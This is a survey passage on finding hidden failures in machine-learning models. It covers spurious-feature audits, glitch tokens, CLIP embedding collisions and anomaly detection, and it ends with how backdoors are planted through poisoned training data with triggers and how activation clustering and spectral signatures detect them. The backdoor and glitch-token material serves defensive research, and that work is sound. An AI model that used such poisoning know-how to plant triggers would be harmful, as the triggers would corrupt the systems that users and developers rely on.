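Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to a Fisher vector classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. This kind of model is not a neural network. SpRAy found four clusters for "horse". In one, the model relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, it relied on a source tag, a line of text in the corner of about a fifth of the horse photographs. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the prediction of "horse", and pasting it onto a photograph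 of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

The researchers had already noticed the tag in individual heatmaps, so this case shows that SpRAy can recover a known shortcut. SpRAy also found a shortcut they had missed when inspecting heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. A neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that preprocessing adds to make a photograph square. For aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue sky. Changing it strongly affected the network's output.

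Preprocessing can create shortcuts in medical scans too. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applied SpRAy to brain-scan classifiers. According to its title, the shortcuts come from skull-stripping, a routine step that removes the skull from the image.

SpRAy compares heatmaps by position, which is probably why the source tag formed two clusters, one for portrait photographs and one for landscape. A feature that changes shape or position within the image should be harder to find. Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to sort images into groups for methods that correct shortcuts, and found that it worked poorly with complex features and with severe imbalance. A handful of images that break the correlation may be too few to form a cluster. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), which extended SpRAy to larger datasets, describes the number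 of clusters as a critical choice.

### Judging neurons by the images that excite them

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) had people judge individual neurons instead of clusters. They used a ResNet-50 classifier made robust by training on images altered to make it misclassify them. Neurons in such models tend to respond to patterns that people can recognise.

The layer before the output has 2,048 neurons, too many to inspect for every class. Singla and Feizi therefore ranked the neurons by their average contribution to each class:

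$$\text{importance}_{k,j}=w_{k,j}\,\bar\phi_j$$

Here w_kj is the weight from neuron j to class k, and φ̄_j is the neuron's average activation on images the model assigns to that class. The formula does not use the model's errors, so it can identify a shortcut that always gives the right answer.

Singla and Feizi showed crowd workers the five images that most activated each of the top five neurons for 232 ImageNet classes. Heatmaps marked the part of each image that activated the neuron, and altered versions of the images exaggerated the feature it responded to. Five workers judged whether that feature was part of the main object (core) or belonged to a separate object or the background (spurious). By majority vote, 160 of the 1,160 neurons were spurious, spread across 93 classes. All five neurons were spurious for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt".

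Five images are a small sample, so for each spurious neuron, another group of workers compared the images that activated it most and least among its top 65. For 152 of the 160 neurons, most workers agreed that the heatmaps marked the same thing in both sets.

Singla and Feizi tested whether these features affect an ordinary ResNet-50 by adding noise to the marked regions. The model's accuracy on photographs of drakes was 95.4%. It fell by at least 41.5 percentage points when the noise covered a spurious region such as the water, but by at most 4.6 points when the noise covered part of the bird. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious feature reduced accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core feature.

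That criterion is lenient because it requires only one such pair among a class's five features. The noise test also can't show that a spurious feature alone is enough to produce the answer. A model might answer "drake" only when an image contains both a duck and water. It would then miss drakes on land but wouldn't label an empty lake "drake".

### Principal components of a class

Neuhaus and colleagues looked specifically for features that produce the answer without the object. They also used a robust ResNet-50, but examined combinations of neurons. Let φ(x) be the activations in the layer before the output, and w_k the weights for class k. Multiplying them neuron by neuron gives each neuron's contribution to the class score:

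$$\psi_k(x)=w_k\odot\phi(x),\qquad f_k(x)=\sum_j \psi_{k,j}(x)+b_k$$

where f_k is the score and b_k a constant. Neuhaus and colleagues ran PCA on these contributions across the training images of one class. The resulting directions v_l describe the main ways in which images of the class differ from one another, for example by having a feeder or not. The contribution of direction l to the score is

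$$\alpha_{k,l}(x)=\Big(\sum_j v_{l,j}\Big)\Big(\sum_j v_{l,j}\,\big[\psi_{k,j}(x)-\bar\psi_{k,j}\big]\Big)$$

where ψ̄_k is the class average and v_lj is the entry of v_l for neuron j. The second factor projects the image's difference from the average onto v_l. The first converts the result into points of class score.

Suppose there are only two neurons, v_l is (0.6, 0.8), and an image's contributions exceed the class average by 3 and 4. The projection is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 and the first factor is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, so this direction adds 1.4 × 5 = 7 points, which is the image's whole advantage over the average (3 + 4). In general, the α values for all directions add up to the class score, apart from a constant.

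For each class, Neuhaus and colleagues took the 128 directions with the most variance. For each direction, they generated a picture that raised α, starting from a plain grey image. They then kept the ten directions whose pictures the model most confidently assigned to the class. If a picture for "hummingbird" shows a feeder and no bird, a feeder alone is probably enough for the model to predict "hummingbird". One researcher looked at these pictures alongside training images and heatmaps, which took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all 1,000. The researcher marked 337 of about 10,000 directions as spurious. A colleague checked them and rejected 15, leaving 322 in 233 classes.

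This is about 3% of the candidates, compared with 14% in Singla and Feizi's study. The stricter definition accounts for at least part of the difference. Neuhaus and colleagues report that the *Salient ImageNet* approach found 630 spurious features in 357 classes when applied to all of ImageNet. It missed the bird feeder as a spurious feature for "hummingbird" because the top neurons for that class all responded to similar images. Principal components are at right angles to one another, which makes such repetition less likely.

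The researchers then looked for real photographs that contained the feature without the object. They sorted nine million images by α and checked the highest-ranked ones by eye. Classifiers labelled feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. Some labelled bees on a feeder as hummingbirds, although "bee" is an ImageNet class.

The published dataset Spurious ImageNet contains 75 such photographs for each of 100 of the 322 features. A model's score is the AUROC for separating these photographs from real test images of the class, using the probability the model gives that class. It scores 1 if it gives every real image a higher probability than every one of these photographs.

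| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet | Spurious ImageNet AUROC | AUROC after removing the spurious directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| EVA-G, trained on larger datasets | 89.8% | 0.919 | 0.925 |

Each photograph in the dataset had to fool at least two of four chosen classifiers, so the scores don't show how often a model mistakes an ordinary feeder for a hummingbird. A weak model also scores lower partly because it gives real hummingbirds low probabilities. The results for VOLO-D5 and EVA-G are more informative because neither model was used to select the photographs. Both still confuse some of them with the real class.

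The last column gives the results of SpuFix, which subtracts the positive part of α for each spurious direction from the class score. SpuFix needs no retraining and lowered the robust model's accuracy by 0.6 points. The improvement is evidence that the directions contribute to the mistakes, but the modest gains for the stronger models suggest that much of their reliance on spurious features does not come through these directions.

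### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

In these examples, someone looked at a heatmap or a group of images and recognised the problem. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut to someone who doesn't know what to look for.

Researchers planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of training images. The images were X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they added the signal to images the model had assigned to other classes. They classified a model as spurious if more than 85% of its answers switched to the class with the planted signal, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every signal and class.

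Adebayo and colleagues then tested three kinds of explanation. Heatmaps mark important pixels. Concept scores, from a method called TCAV, measure how strongly an answer depends on a concept the user supplies. Influence rankings list the training examples that most affected an answer.

Heatmaps couldn't reveal the tag on images that didn't contain it, so a user who checked only ordinary images would miss it. On images with the tag, heatmaps often marked it even when the model didn't use it. Across four heatmap methods and three datasets, the average similarity to a map marking only the tag was 0.68 for models that relied on the tag and 0.60 for normal models. All the heatmap methods performed poorly on the blur, even when the researchers knew it was there.

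In a separate study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some of them received a warning about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
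| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Heatmaps | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the spurious model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked for people without a warning. But these people still seem to have had some doubts about the model, though not enough to reject it. All three explanations lowered their median rating of it from 4 to 3, a statistically significant difference, and those shown heatmaps or concept scores also rated it below the normal model.

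Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations contain more information than people can see. For each of three planted signals, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models on pictures of simple shapes. They then trained a classifier to predict from a single explanation which kind of model it came from, and tested it on models not used in its training. The classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time with heatmaps, 80% to 89% with influential examples and 71% to 74% with concepts, where guessing would give 50%. Heatmaps gave some information about the kind of model even for images without the planted signal.

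Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the similarity measure used for heatmaps. In a simple test with a known signal, perfect heatmaps scored 1.000 and pure noise scored 0.965, so the gap between 0.68 and 0.60 is hard to interpret.

However, their own result doesn't show that anyone could find an unknown shortcut. The classifier learned from 70 models with the same planted signal, so the shortcut was effectively known in advance. An auditor with one suspect model has no such examples.

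SpRAy, *Salient ImageNet* and the principal components avoid one of the problems identified by Adebayo and colleagues, who advise users to compute explanations on images that contain the suspected signal. The three methods search a whole dataset and show users such images even if they don't yet suspect a signal. False alarms remain a problem, so tests such as pasting a tag onto a car still matter. Signals that people can't easily see are also still a problem. Singla and Feizi acknowledge that their approach may miss signals without a location in the image, such as a person's gender, and all three methods would probably miss a slight blur.

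### Replacing the human inspector

Two projects have automated part of the judgement. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, describe each neuron by the roughly 30 images that excite it most, cropped to the relevant part. SemanticLens averages their CLIP embeddings and compares the result with two lists of phrases that the user writes, one of valid concepts and one of spurious concepts. A neuron's spurious score is its similarity to the closest phrase on the spurious list, minus its similarity to an empty phrase:

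$$a^{\text{spur}}=\max_{s\,\in\,\text{spurious list}}\big[\cos(\vartheta,\vartheta_s)-\cos(\vartheta,\vartheta_{\text{empty}})\big]$$

where ϑ is the neuron's average embedding. A separate relevance score shows how much the neuron contributes to a class.

For "ox", the valid list included curved horns and a wide muzzle. Some important neurons matched no phrase, so the researchers inspected them by hand and found that they responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all of which often appear in ImageNet's photographs of oxen. SemanticLens therefore automates the check for concepts the user can name and leaves fewer neurons for a person to inspect. In an audit of 26 more classes, every class had important neurons for spurious or background features, such as snow for "shovel".

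A neuron can respond to palm trees without having much effect on the model's answer. To test the effect on the answer, Dreyer and colleagues generated pictures of palm trees, carts or Indian people with no ox. The model's "ox" score separated each of these sets from pictures of real oxen with an AUROC above 0.98, so each feature alone caused little confusion. When a picture contained all three, the AUROC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the model's top five answers more than half the time. Testing the features only one at a time would have underestimated this problem.

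Removing the labelled neurons is another way to check whether the labels are complete. Researchers used SemanticLens to identify 40 of 512 neurons in a skin cancer classifier that respond to artefacts such as rulers, plasters and red skin. Removing these neurons raised accuracy on clean melanoma images from 71.4% to 72.8%. But accuracy on harmless lesions still dropped by more than 20% when the researchers tinted them red. Retraining with artificial artefacts worked much better, which suggests that other neurons also carried information about the artefacts.

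Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, used a language model to decide which features are spurious. They returned to the example of collapsed lungs and chest drains, using 1,152 training X-rays in which every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did. A sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary, produced 12,288 features. They kept the 120 that best separated the two classes and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to score each from 0 to 10.

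When asked about tubes and drains, Claude gave 24 features a score of at least 8. When asked more generally about cues that aren't evidence of a collapsed lung, it scored 38 features that high, including some for heart-monitor leads, printed text and image borders. Claude had no drain labels, but the general prompt mentioned medical equipment, and researchers have written about the chest-drain shortcut since 2019. This makes it a weaker test than one with a shortcut nobody has described.

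Fel and colleagues used the high-scoring features to find directions in the activations, then trained classifiers with a penalty for relying on them. Accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of disease and drain was 33.3% with ordinary training, 56.0% with training on balanced data, and at least 56.0% with several versions of the penalty. The directions derived from Claude's scores contained about 98% of the length of the direction computed from real drain labels.

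The procedure still used drain labels in two places. The researchers computed the directions from 600 X-rays chosen to balance disease and drains, and tuned the penalty on a similarly balanced validation set. An auditor who didn't know about drains couldn't build either set. Each group in the test set had only 25 patients, so an accuracy of 56% has a standard error of about 10 points.

These results don't give an error rate for Claude's individual judgements, because retraining tests all 38 selected features together and might work just as well if several were harmless. As a rough human benchmark, the second labeller in Neuhaus and colleagues' study rejected 4% of the features that the first had marked as spurious. That figure covers only false alarms. We don't know how often people or language models miss spurious features.

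## Failures predicted from odd geometry in embeddings

In the work on spurious features, a person or a language model had to recognise a feature as irrelevant before anyone tested it. Two other lines of research started from something odd in how a model's embeddings were arranged. In each, the researchers didn't yet know of any failure, and found one by testing the inputs involved.

### Tokens that a model cannot repeat

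A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and other short strings from a fixed vocabulary. A table gives each token an embedding, a vector that is all the rest of the network receives about that token. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, clustered GPT-2's token embeddings with k-means and looked up the token nearest to the centre of each cluster to see what the cluster was about. The same few strange strings kept turning up, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint", even though they rarely belonged to those clusters. Many of these tokens were among the closest to the average of all 50,257 embeddings, but they did not have the shortest vectors, as Rumbelow and Watkins had wrongly guessed.

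When Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". An older GPT-3 model evaded such requests, substituted other words or insulted the user. They then tried similar prompts with every token in the vocabulary and found 374 that the models could not repeat. They judged 241 of these "merely confused", such as "ysics", which ChatGPT repeated as "physics". The others caused it to stall or say something unrelated.

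Their published lists allow a rough check of how well the geometry predicted the behaviour. One has the 50 tokens whose embeddings are closest to the average in GPT-J, an open model with the same vocabulary, and the other has 141 "weird" tokens from the prompting. Of the 50, 37 are also among the 141, and the remaining 13 are fragments of characters that cannot be displayed alone. Fifty random tokens would include, on average, about 0.14 of the 141. The overlap is far too large to be chance, though the lists may not be fully independent because the search began with tokens near the average.

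Commenters on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* traced several of the strings to usernames on a Reddit forum where people count upwards, one number per post. The text that OpenAI used to build the vocabulary probably contained these names very often, while the text it used to train the models omitted most of them.

### Why a rare token keeps its starting vector

Before training, each token's embedding e_i is a list of small random numbers. With the simplest training algorithm, each step changes it by

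$$e_i \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,e_i-\eta\sum_{t:\,x_t=i} g_t$$

where η is the learning rate, x_t is the token at position t, and g_t measures how the loss responds to the embedding at that position. The constant λ is weight decay, which shrinks parameters a little at every step and which some developers switch off for embeddings. If token i never occurs, the sum is empty. Without weight decay, the embedding keeps its random starting values. With ηλ = 0.00003, it shrinks to about 5% of its original length after 100,000 steps. Either way, the rest of the network never learns what to do with that vector.

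A model also has a table of output vectors u_i, which it compares with its final activation h to score each possible next token. Training moves these vectors even for tokens that never occur in the training data, because it pushes u_i away from h whenever token i is not the right answer. The push is proportional to the probability the model gave that token. Since tokens that never occur are never the right answer, their vectors are only ever pushed away, and they end up pointing in a similar direction. GPT-2 uses the same table for input and output, so its unused tokens bunch together. GPT-J has separate tables.

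Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, turned this reasoning into an automatic indicator with a version for each design:

$$\text{separate tables: } s_i=\lVert e_i\rVert \qquad\qquad \text{shared table: } s_i=1-\frac{u_i\cdot\bar u}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert\bar u\rVert}$$

Here ū is the average vector of tokens known to be unused, such as placeholders. A low score is suspicious in both cases, because it means the input vector is short or the output vector points the same way as those of unused tokens. Land and Bartolo took the 2% of tokens with the lowest scores and prompted the model to repeat each one. They counted a token as confirmed if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more.

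The tests covered open models from families including GPT-2, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma. The indicator's precision, the share of flagged tokens that prompting confirmed as under-trained, was typically between 5% and 50%. It ranged from 0.5% for Jamba (6 of 1,280) to 83% for Qwen1.5 32B (2,450 of 2,966). Much of this variation comes from the fixed cut-off, which flags about 2% of each vocabulary. If only 0.2% of a vocabulary is under-trained, precision can't exceed 10%, even with a perfect ranking. Low precision may therefore just mean that the model has few under-trained tokens. Since each check takes only a few short prompts, a precision of 5% is still practical for an auditor.

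GlitchHunter, a detector published a few weeks earlier in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024), also uses the embeddings. It links tokens with similar embeddings into a graph and tests the clusters it finds. Two later detectors also use what happens inside the model when it processes a token. *GlitchProber* (2024) checks for unusual attention patterns and activations in the middle layers. *GlitchMiner* (2024) relies less on clusters and uses gradients to search for tokens that leave the model most uncertain about the next token.

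### Glitch tokens in recent models

Recent models still have such tokens, though the counts depend heavily on the definition. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, to repeat every token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters. The models failed at least one task on between 11.9% and 19.5% of tokens. Land and Bartolo typically found that such tokens made up only 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary, but they tested only the most suspicious tokens and only for repetition. Spelling and counting characters are hard for language models in general because the models receive tokens, not letters, so many of the tokens Tang and colleagues counted are probably not rare in training.

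Tang and colleagues' repair method helps locate the fault. It replaces a glitch token with other tokens that spell the same text, leaving the model unchanged. One such glitch token is "rastructure", which the tokenizer forms while building "Infrastructure" and which probably seldom appears alone. Choosing the best replacement for each token fixed 85% of them on average, and 82% of those that had failed the repetition task. The models could evidently handle most of these strings, so the problem lay in how the token represented them. Simply splitting each token into the two pieces it was built from fixed about 40% in the three models where they tried it.

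Embeddings from an open model can also expose failures in a closed one. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* documentation, the vocabulary of this open model extends the one used for GPT-4o. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, used gpt-oss's embeddings to choose tokens to test on GPT-5. GPT-5 replied with a Malayalam word when asked to repeat an Abkhaz word meaning "population". Finke also took the Chinese tokens with the longest embedding vectors, many of them phrases from gambling and adult websites, and asked GPT-5 to translate each one four times. It failed all four times on 19 of the 49 tokens in the published table. Claude 4, tested as a control, always answered correctly.

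These tokens had unusually long vectors, so an auditor looking for short ones would have missed them. Finke had no settled explanation for their length, and one reader objected that length reflects many factors at once. The theory of rare tokens explains why short vectors are suspicious, but it doesn't imply that long ones are safe.

### Different inputs with nearly the same embedding

Domino uses CLIP to embed photographs and phrases. Many image generators have also used it to encode prompts, and many chat models have used it to encode pictures. If CLIP gives two inputs the same vector, a system that receives only that vector must treat them alike. If the two inputs require different outputs, the system will get at least one wrong, and an auditor can predict this without labelled data.

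Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, built MultiMon to find such collisions in CLIP's text encoder. MultiMon compares every pair of sentences in a collection by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. It keeps the 150 pairs with the highest CLIP similarity among those whose similarity is below 0.7 under DistilRoBERTa, a separate text model. GPT-4 then describes general patterns in these pairs, such as ignoring negation or confusing "a few" with "many". For each pattern, GPT-4 writes 82 new pairs, and MultiMon counts how many have a CLIP similarity above 0.88.

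Two collections of captions yielded 14 patterns. For 12 of them, at least half of the new pairs passed the 0.88 threshold. The language model's training data might already have covered CLIP's weaknesses, so Tong and colleagues also prompted it for patterns without showing any pairs. This produced only 2 of the 14, and new pairs written from these descriptions passed 29.3% of the time.

High similarity shows that CLIP confuses two sentences, but an image generator might not, so Tong and colleagues gave 100 MultiMon pairs to Midjourney 5.1 and three versions of Stable Diffusion. They also tested 100 control pairs, which GPT-4 produced after seeing random pairs of captions instead of colliding ones. Two of the researchers labelled the images without knowing which set they came from. At least one image was wrong for 80% of the MultiMon pairs and 20% of the control pairs. The two sets differed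 only in whether the starting captions collided, so the difference in failure rates measures how much the geometry contributed.

CLIP may not be the whole cause, however. Tong and colleagues took 27 prompts that they had used as illustrations and tried them on DeepFloyd, which encodes prompts with the language model T5, and on DALL-E 3, whose text encoder is not public. About 70% of the prompts failed on each. T5 may miss many of the same distinctions as CLIP, or image generators of the time may have handled these prompts badly whatever encoder they used. The first explanation has some support, because when Tong and colleagues ran MultiMon on T5, it found eight patterns, six of which were also present in CLIP.

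### CLIP-blind pairs

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to CLIP's image encoder, using DINOv2, a model trained on images alone, as the reference. The researchers searched two large collections for pairs of images with a CLIP similarity above 0.95 and a DINOv2 similarity below 0.6, which they called CLIP-blind pairs. They looked at each pair, identified the visible difference and wrote a simple question about it, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. The result was MMVP, a benchmark of 150 pairs and 300 questions. GPT-4 sorted the differences into nine patterns:

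- orientation and direction
- presence of specific features
- state and condition
- quantity
- position and context
- colour and appearance
- physical structure
- text
- viewpoint

A model scores a point only if it answers correctly for both images in a pair, so random guessing gives 25%. In late 2023, every model tested except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below chance, and GPT-4V scored more than 50 points below people. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, they got about 92% of the pairs right, so comparing 95.7% with the models' pair scores slightly exaggerates the gap.

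A score below 25% suggests that a model can't tell the two images in a pair apart. Such a model gives the same answer for both, so it gets 50% of the individual questions right but none of the pairs.

The researchers also gave CLIP a simpler matching test and compared its scores with those of chat models. For LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which use CLIP to process pictures, the correlation between its scores and theirs across the nine patterns was above 0.7. With only nine data points, a correlation of 0.7 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.9. MMVP also contains only colliding pairs, with no control group like MultiMon's, so low scores might partly reflect a general difficulty with small visual details.

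### What a collision does and does not prove

A similarity of 0.95 is not a true collision. For two vectors of length 1 at an angle θ, the distance between them is

$$\lVert a-b\rVert=\sqrt{2-2\cos\theta}$$

Two unit-length embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are 0.32 apart, compared with 1.41 for embeddings at right angles. At MultiMon's similarity threshold of 0.88, the Euclidean distance is 0.49. A sensitive enough system could still use this difference.

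More importantly, the system may receive more than the vector that collides. CLIP's image encoder produces one summary vector for the whole image and a separate vector for each small patch. The search for CLIP-blind pairs compared summary vectors, but LLaVA-1.5 receives the 576 patch vectors. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) compared CLIP with three chat models that use exactly the same image encoder. One of its benchmarks was What'sUp, whose paired images differ only in the position of an object. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model got right.

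| Model | MMVP | What'sUp, left or right |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, summary vector only | 14.0 | 1.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 36.0 | 93.2 |
| Phi-3-V-3.8B | 30.7 | 95.1 |
| LLaMA-3-V-8B | 50.0 | 96.1 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 |

CLIP got 49.0% of the individual left-or-right questions right but only 1.9% of the pairs, just as one would expect from a model that can't distinguish the images. The chat models could, so the encoder had kept the information. (LLaVA-1.5 scored below 25% on MMVP in *Eyes Wide Shut?*. Li and colleagues turned the questions into captions and scored the model by its probability of answering "yes", so the two results aren't directly comparable.)

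Li and colleagues then trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 that received only the summary vector. It answered 8.7% of the left-or-right pairs correctly, compared with 68.9% for a version trained the same way on patch vectors. The summary vector can therefore be used to predict failures in a model that depends on it, but is much less useful for predicting failures in a model that also receives the patch vectors.

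Even a single vector can hold the missing detail if the encoder receives the question along with the image. Li and colleagues converted LLaVA-1.5 into a model that produces one vector per image. It got 95.1% of the left-or-right pairs correct when the prompt included the question, and none when it didn't.

High similarity may also be correct. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) points out that two images with opposite labels can share enough other content to deserve similar vectors. Two photographs of the same dog facing opposite ways are alike for most purposes, so their similarity is a fault only if the system has to answer questions about direction. Crowded scenes cause a different problem. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) shows that as the number of objects in an image grows, the image's vector moves further from each object's label. With more than six to eight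 objects, it is no closer to those labels than a random-noise image's vector is.

The MMVP scores from 2023 are a poor guide to current models. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), a different test of weaknesses in models that handle images and text, suggests that models have improved unevenly. GPT-5's accuracy across three task categories ranged from 42.4% to 71.1%, and GPT-5.5's from 55.8% to 84.7%. The benchmark doesn't show whether colliding embeddings cause the remaining errors.

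### When geometry alone predicts a failure

In both lines of research, researchers had a reason to expect failure before anyone observed it. A network can't have learned to use a vector it never received in training, and a system can't give different answers to inputs it receives as identical. Without such a reason, a cluster or an outlier is only a place to look for failures. The reason must also apply to the system under test, as the patch vectors show.

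Each candidate was also easy to test because the right answer was obvious. The correct reply to "repeat this string" is the string itself, and anyone can see which way a dog is facing. A precision as low as 5% was therefore tolerable for glitch tokens, but it would be far less tolerable if a radiologist had to examine every candidate.

The chest-drain failure met neither condition. Separate clusters for X-rays with and without drains give no reason to expect errors, and confirming the failure required a radiologist's labels. Similar difficulties arise when a language model misapplies a legal rule. The words are usually common and have well-trained embeddings, the mistake occurs in the layers that combine them, and only someone who knows the law can recognise it.

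Some failures are easy to test for but can't be predicted from odd geometry in the token embeddings. Hruss (2026), in *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, reports that a message consisting of "see the below" and a dash made Claude Opus 5 produce very strange responses, apparently because the model tried to continue the message instead of replying. Anyone can reproduce this in seconds, but the words are all common, and the embedding table has no entry for the whole phrase. To find this failure from the model's internals, an auditor would have to examine the activations that the whole message produces.

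## Anomaly detection on activations

An auditor can look for unknown failures by recording a model's activations on trusted inputs, where they believe the model works normally, and checking whether new inputs produce different activations. Each new input gets an anomaly score, which measures how far its activations lie from those of the trusted inputs, and the auditor investigates inputs that score above a threshold. This method is useful because an auditor can't list every phrase that might confuse a model, and it doesn't require knowing in advance what the anomaly will be.

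A common score is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how the trusted activations vary:

$$d(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

Here x is the activation vector of the new input, μ is the average of the trusted vectors, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and which ones vary together.

Suppose there are only two activations, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a correlation of 0.9 between them. The formula becomes

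$$d(x)=\sqrt{\frac{x_1^2+x_2^2-1.8\,x_1x_2}{0.19}}$$

Two new inputs have activations of (2, 2) and (2, −2). Both are at a Euclidean distance of 2.8 from the average, and no single activation is very unusual. But their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9. The second input's distance is larger because its two activations moved in opposite directions, which they almost never do in the trusted data.

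For a classifier, the usual version computes a separate average for each class and takes the distance to the nearest one. For language models, Σ is hard to estimate because it is so large. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, has 2,304 activations per token at each layer, so Σ has about 2.7 million distinct entries, and a few thousand trusted inputs give only a rough estimate of them.

### Poisoned training data

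Some of the earliest tests of anomaly detection on activations involved backdoors, which are failures that an attacker plants by tampering with the training data. For example, the attacker might add photographs of stop signs with a sticker, labelled as speed limit signs. The trained model classifies ordinary signs correctly but classifies any stop sign with the sticker as a speed limit sign. A behavioural test won't reveal this unless it includes the sticker, which is called the trigger.

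When any training example might be poisoned, the defender has no trusted inputs. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) looked for a group of examples that stands apart from the rest of its class. They trained a network on the suspect data and recorded the last hidden layer's activations for every training example. Then, for each class separately, they reduced the activations to ten dimensions and split them into two clusters with k-means. If the speed limit class has been poisoned with stickered stop signs, one cluster should hold the real speed limit signs and the other the stop signs.

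K-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so Chen and colleagues tried three ways to tell whether the split means anything:

- **Size.** Clean classes often split roughly in half, while poisoned ones split according to the share of poison, such as 15% and 85%. But two clean classes split 30/70, and one class with 30% poison split 29/71.
- **Silhouette score**, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. It ranged from 0.07 to 0.11 for clean classes and from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned ones, so the ranges overlap slightly.
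- **Retraining without the suspect cluster.** The new model then classifies the examples left out. It mostly gives clean examples their original label and poisoned ones the label of the class they came from. This check separated every clean class from every poisoned one, but requires training another model.

On handwritten digits with 10% poisoned data, activation clustering separated poisoned from clean examples with nearly 100% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. Activation clustering also worked perfectly on film reviews, where the poisoned examples were positive reviews labelled as negative, with a made-up signature at the end as the trigger.

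Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used a score for each example instead of clusters. For each class, their method finds the direction v along which the activations vary most, and scores example i by how far it lies from the class average in that direction:

$$\tau_i=\big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

where R(x_i) is the example's activation vector and R̄ the class average. It removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the model.

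The method works only if v points from the clean examples towards the poisoned ones. If a share ε of the class is poisoned and the two groups' averages are a distance D apart, the poison adds ε(1 − ε)D² to the variance along the line between them. This has to outweigh the natural variation within the class. Tran and colleagues proved that the scores separate the groups reliably if

$$D^2\ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

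where σ² is an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction. With 5% poison, the averages must be about 11σ apart, and with 1% poison about 24σ. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may succeed with less. Small amounts of poison can still do a lot of harm. According to *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which studies the method on models of program code, poisoning 1% of the data was enough for attacks that always succeeded.

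Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. In most runs it removed all or nearly all of them. It did worst on aeroplanes labelled as birds, apparently with a single grey pixel as the trigger, leaving 57 of 250 poisoned images in the data. The model had also learned this backdoor least well, classifying only 74% of triggered test images as birds. After retraining on the cleaned data, it classified 2% of them as birds, close to the 1.2% for a model trained without poisoned images.

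The defender doesn't know which class is poisoned, so the algorithm removes examples from every class. If the defender allows for 250 poisoned images per class, the algorithm removes 375 images from each of ten classes, or 3,750 in total. Even if these include all 250 poisoned images, 93% of them are clean. Losing the clean images hardly matters for training, since the retrained models were as accurate as before, but having so many would matter if a person had to inspect every removed image.

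Both methods thus depend on the poisoned group being well separated from the rest of its class. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) warns that subtle triggers, such as a single pixel, may not separate the groups well enough for clustering.

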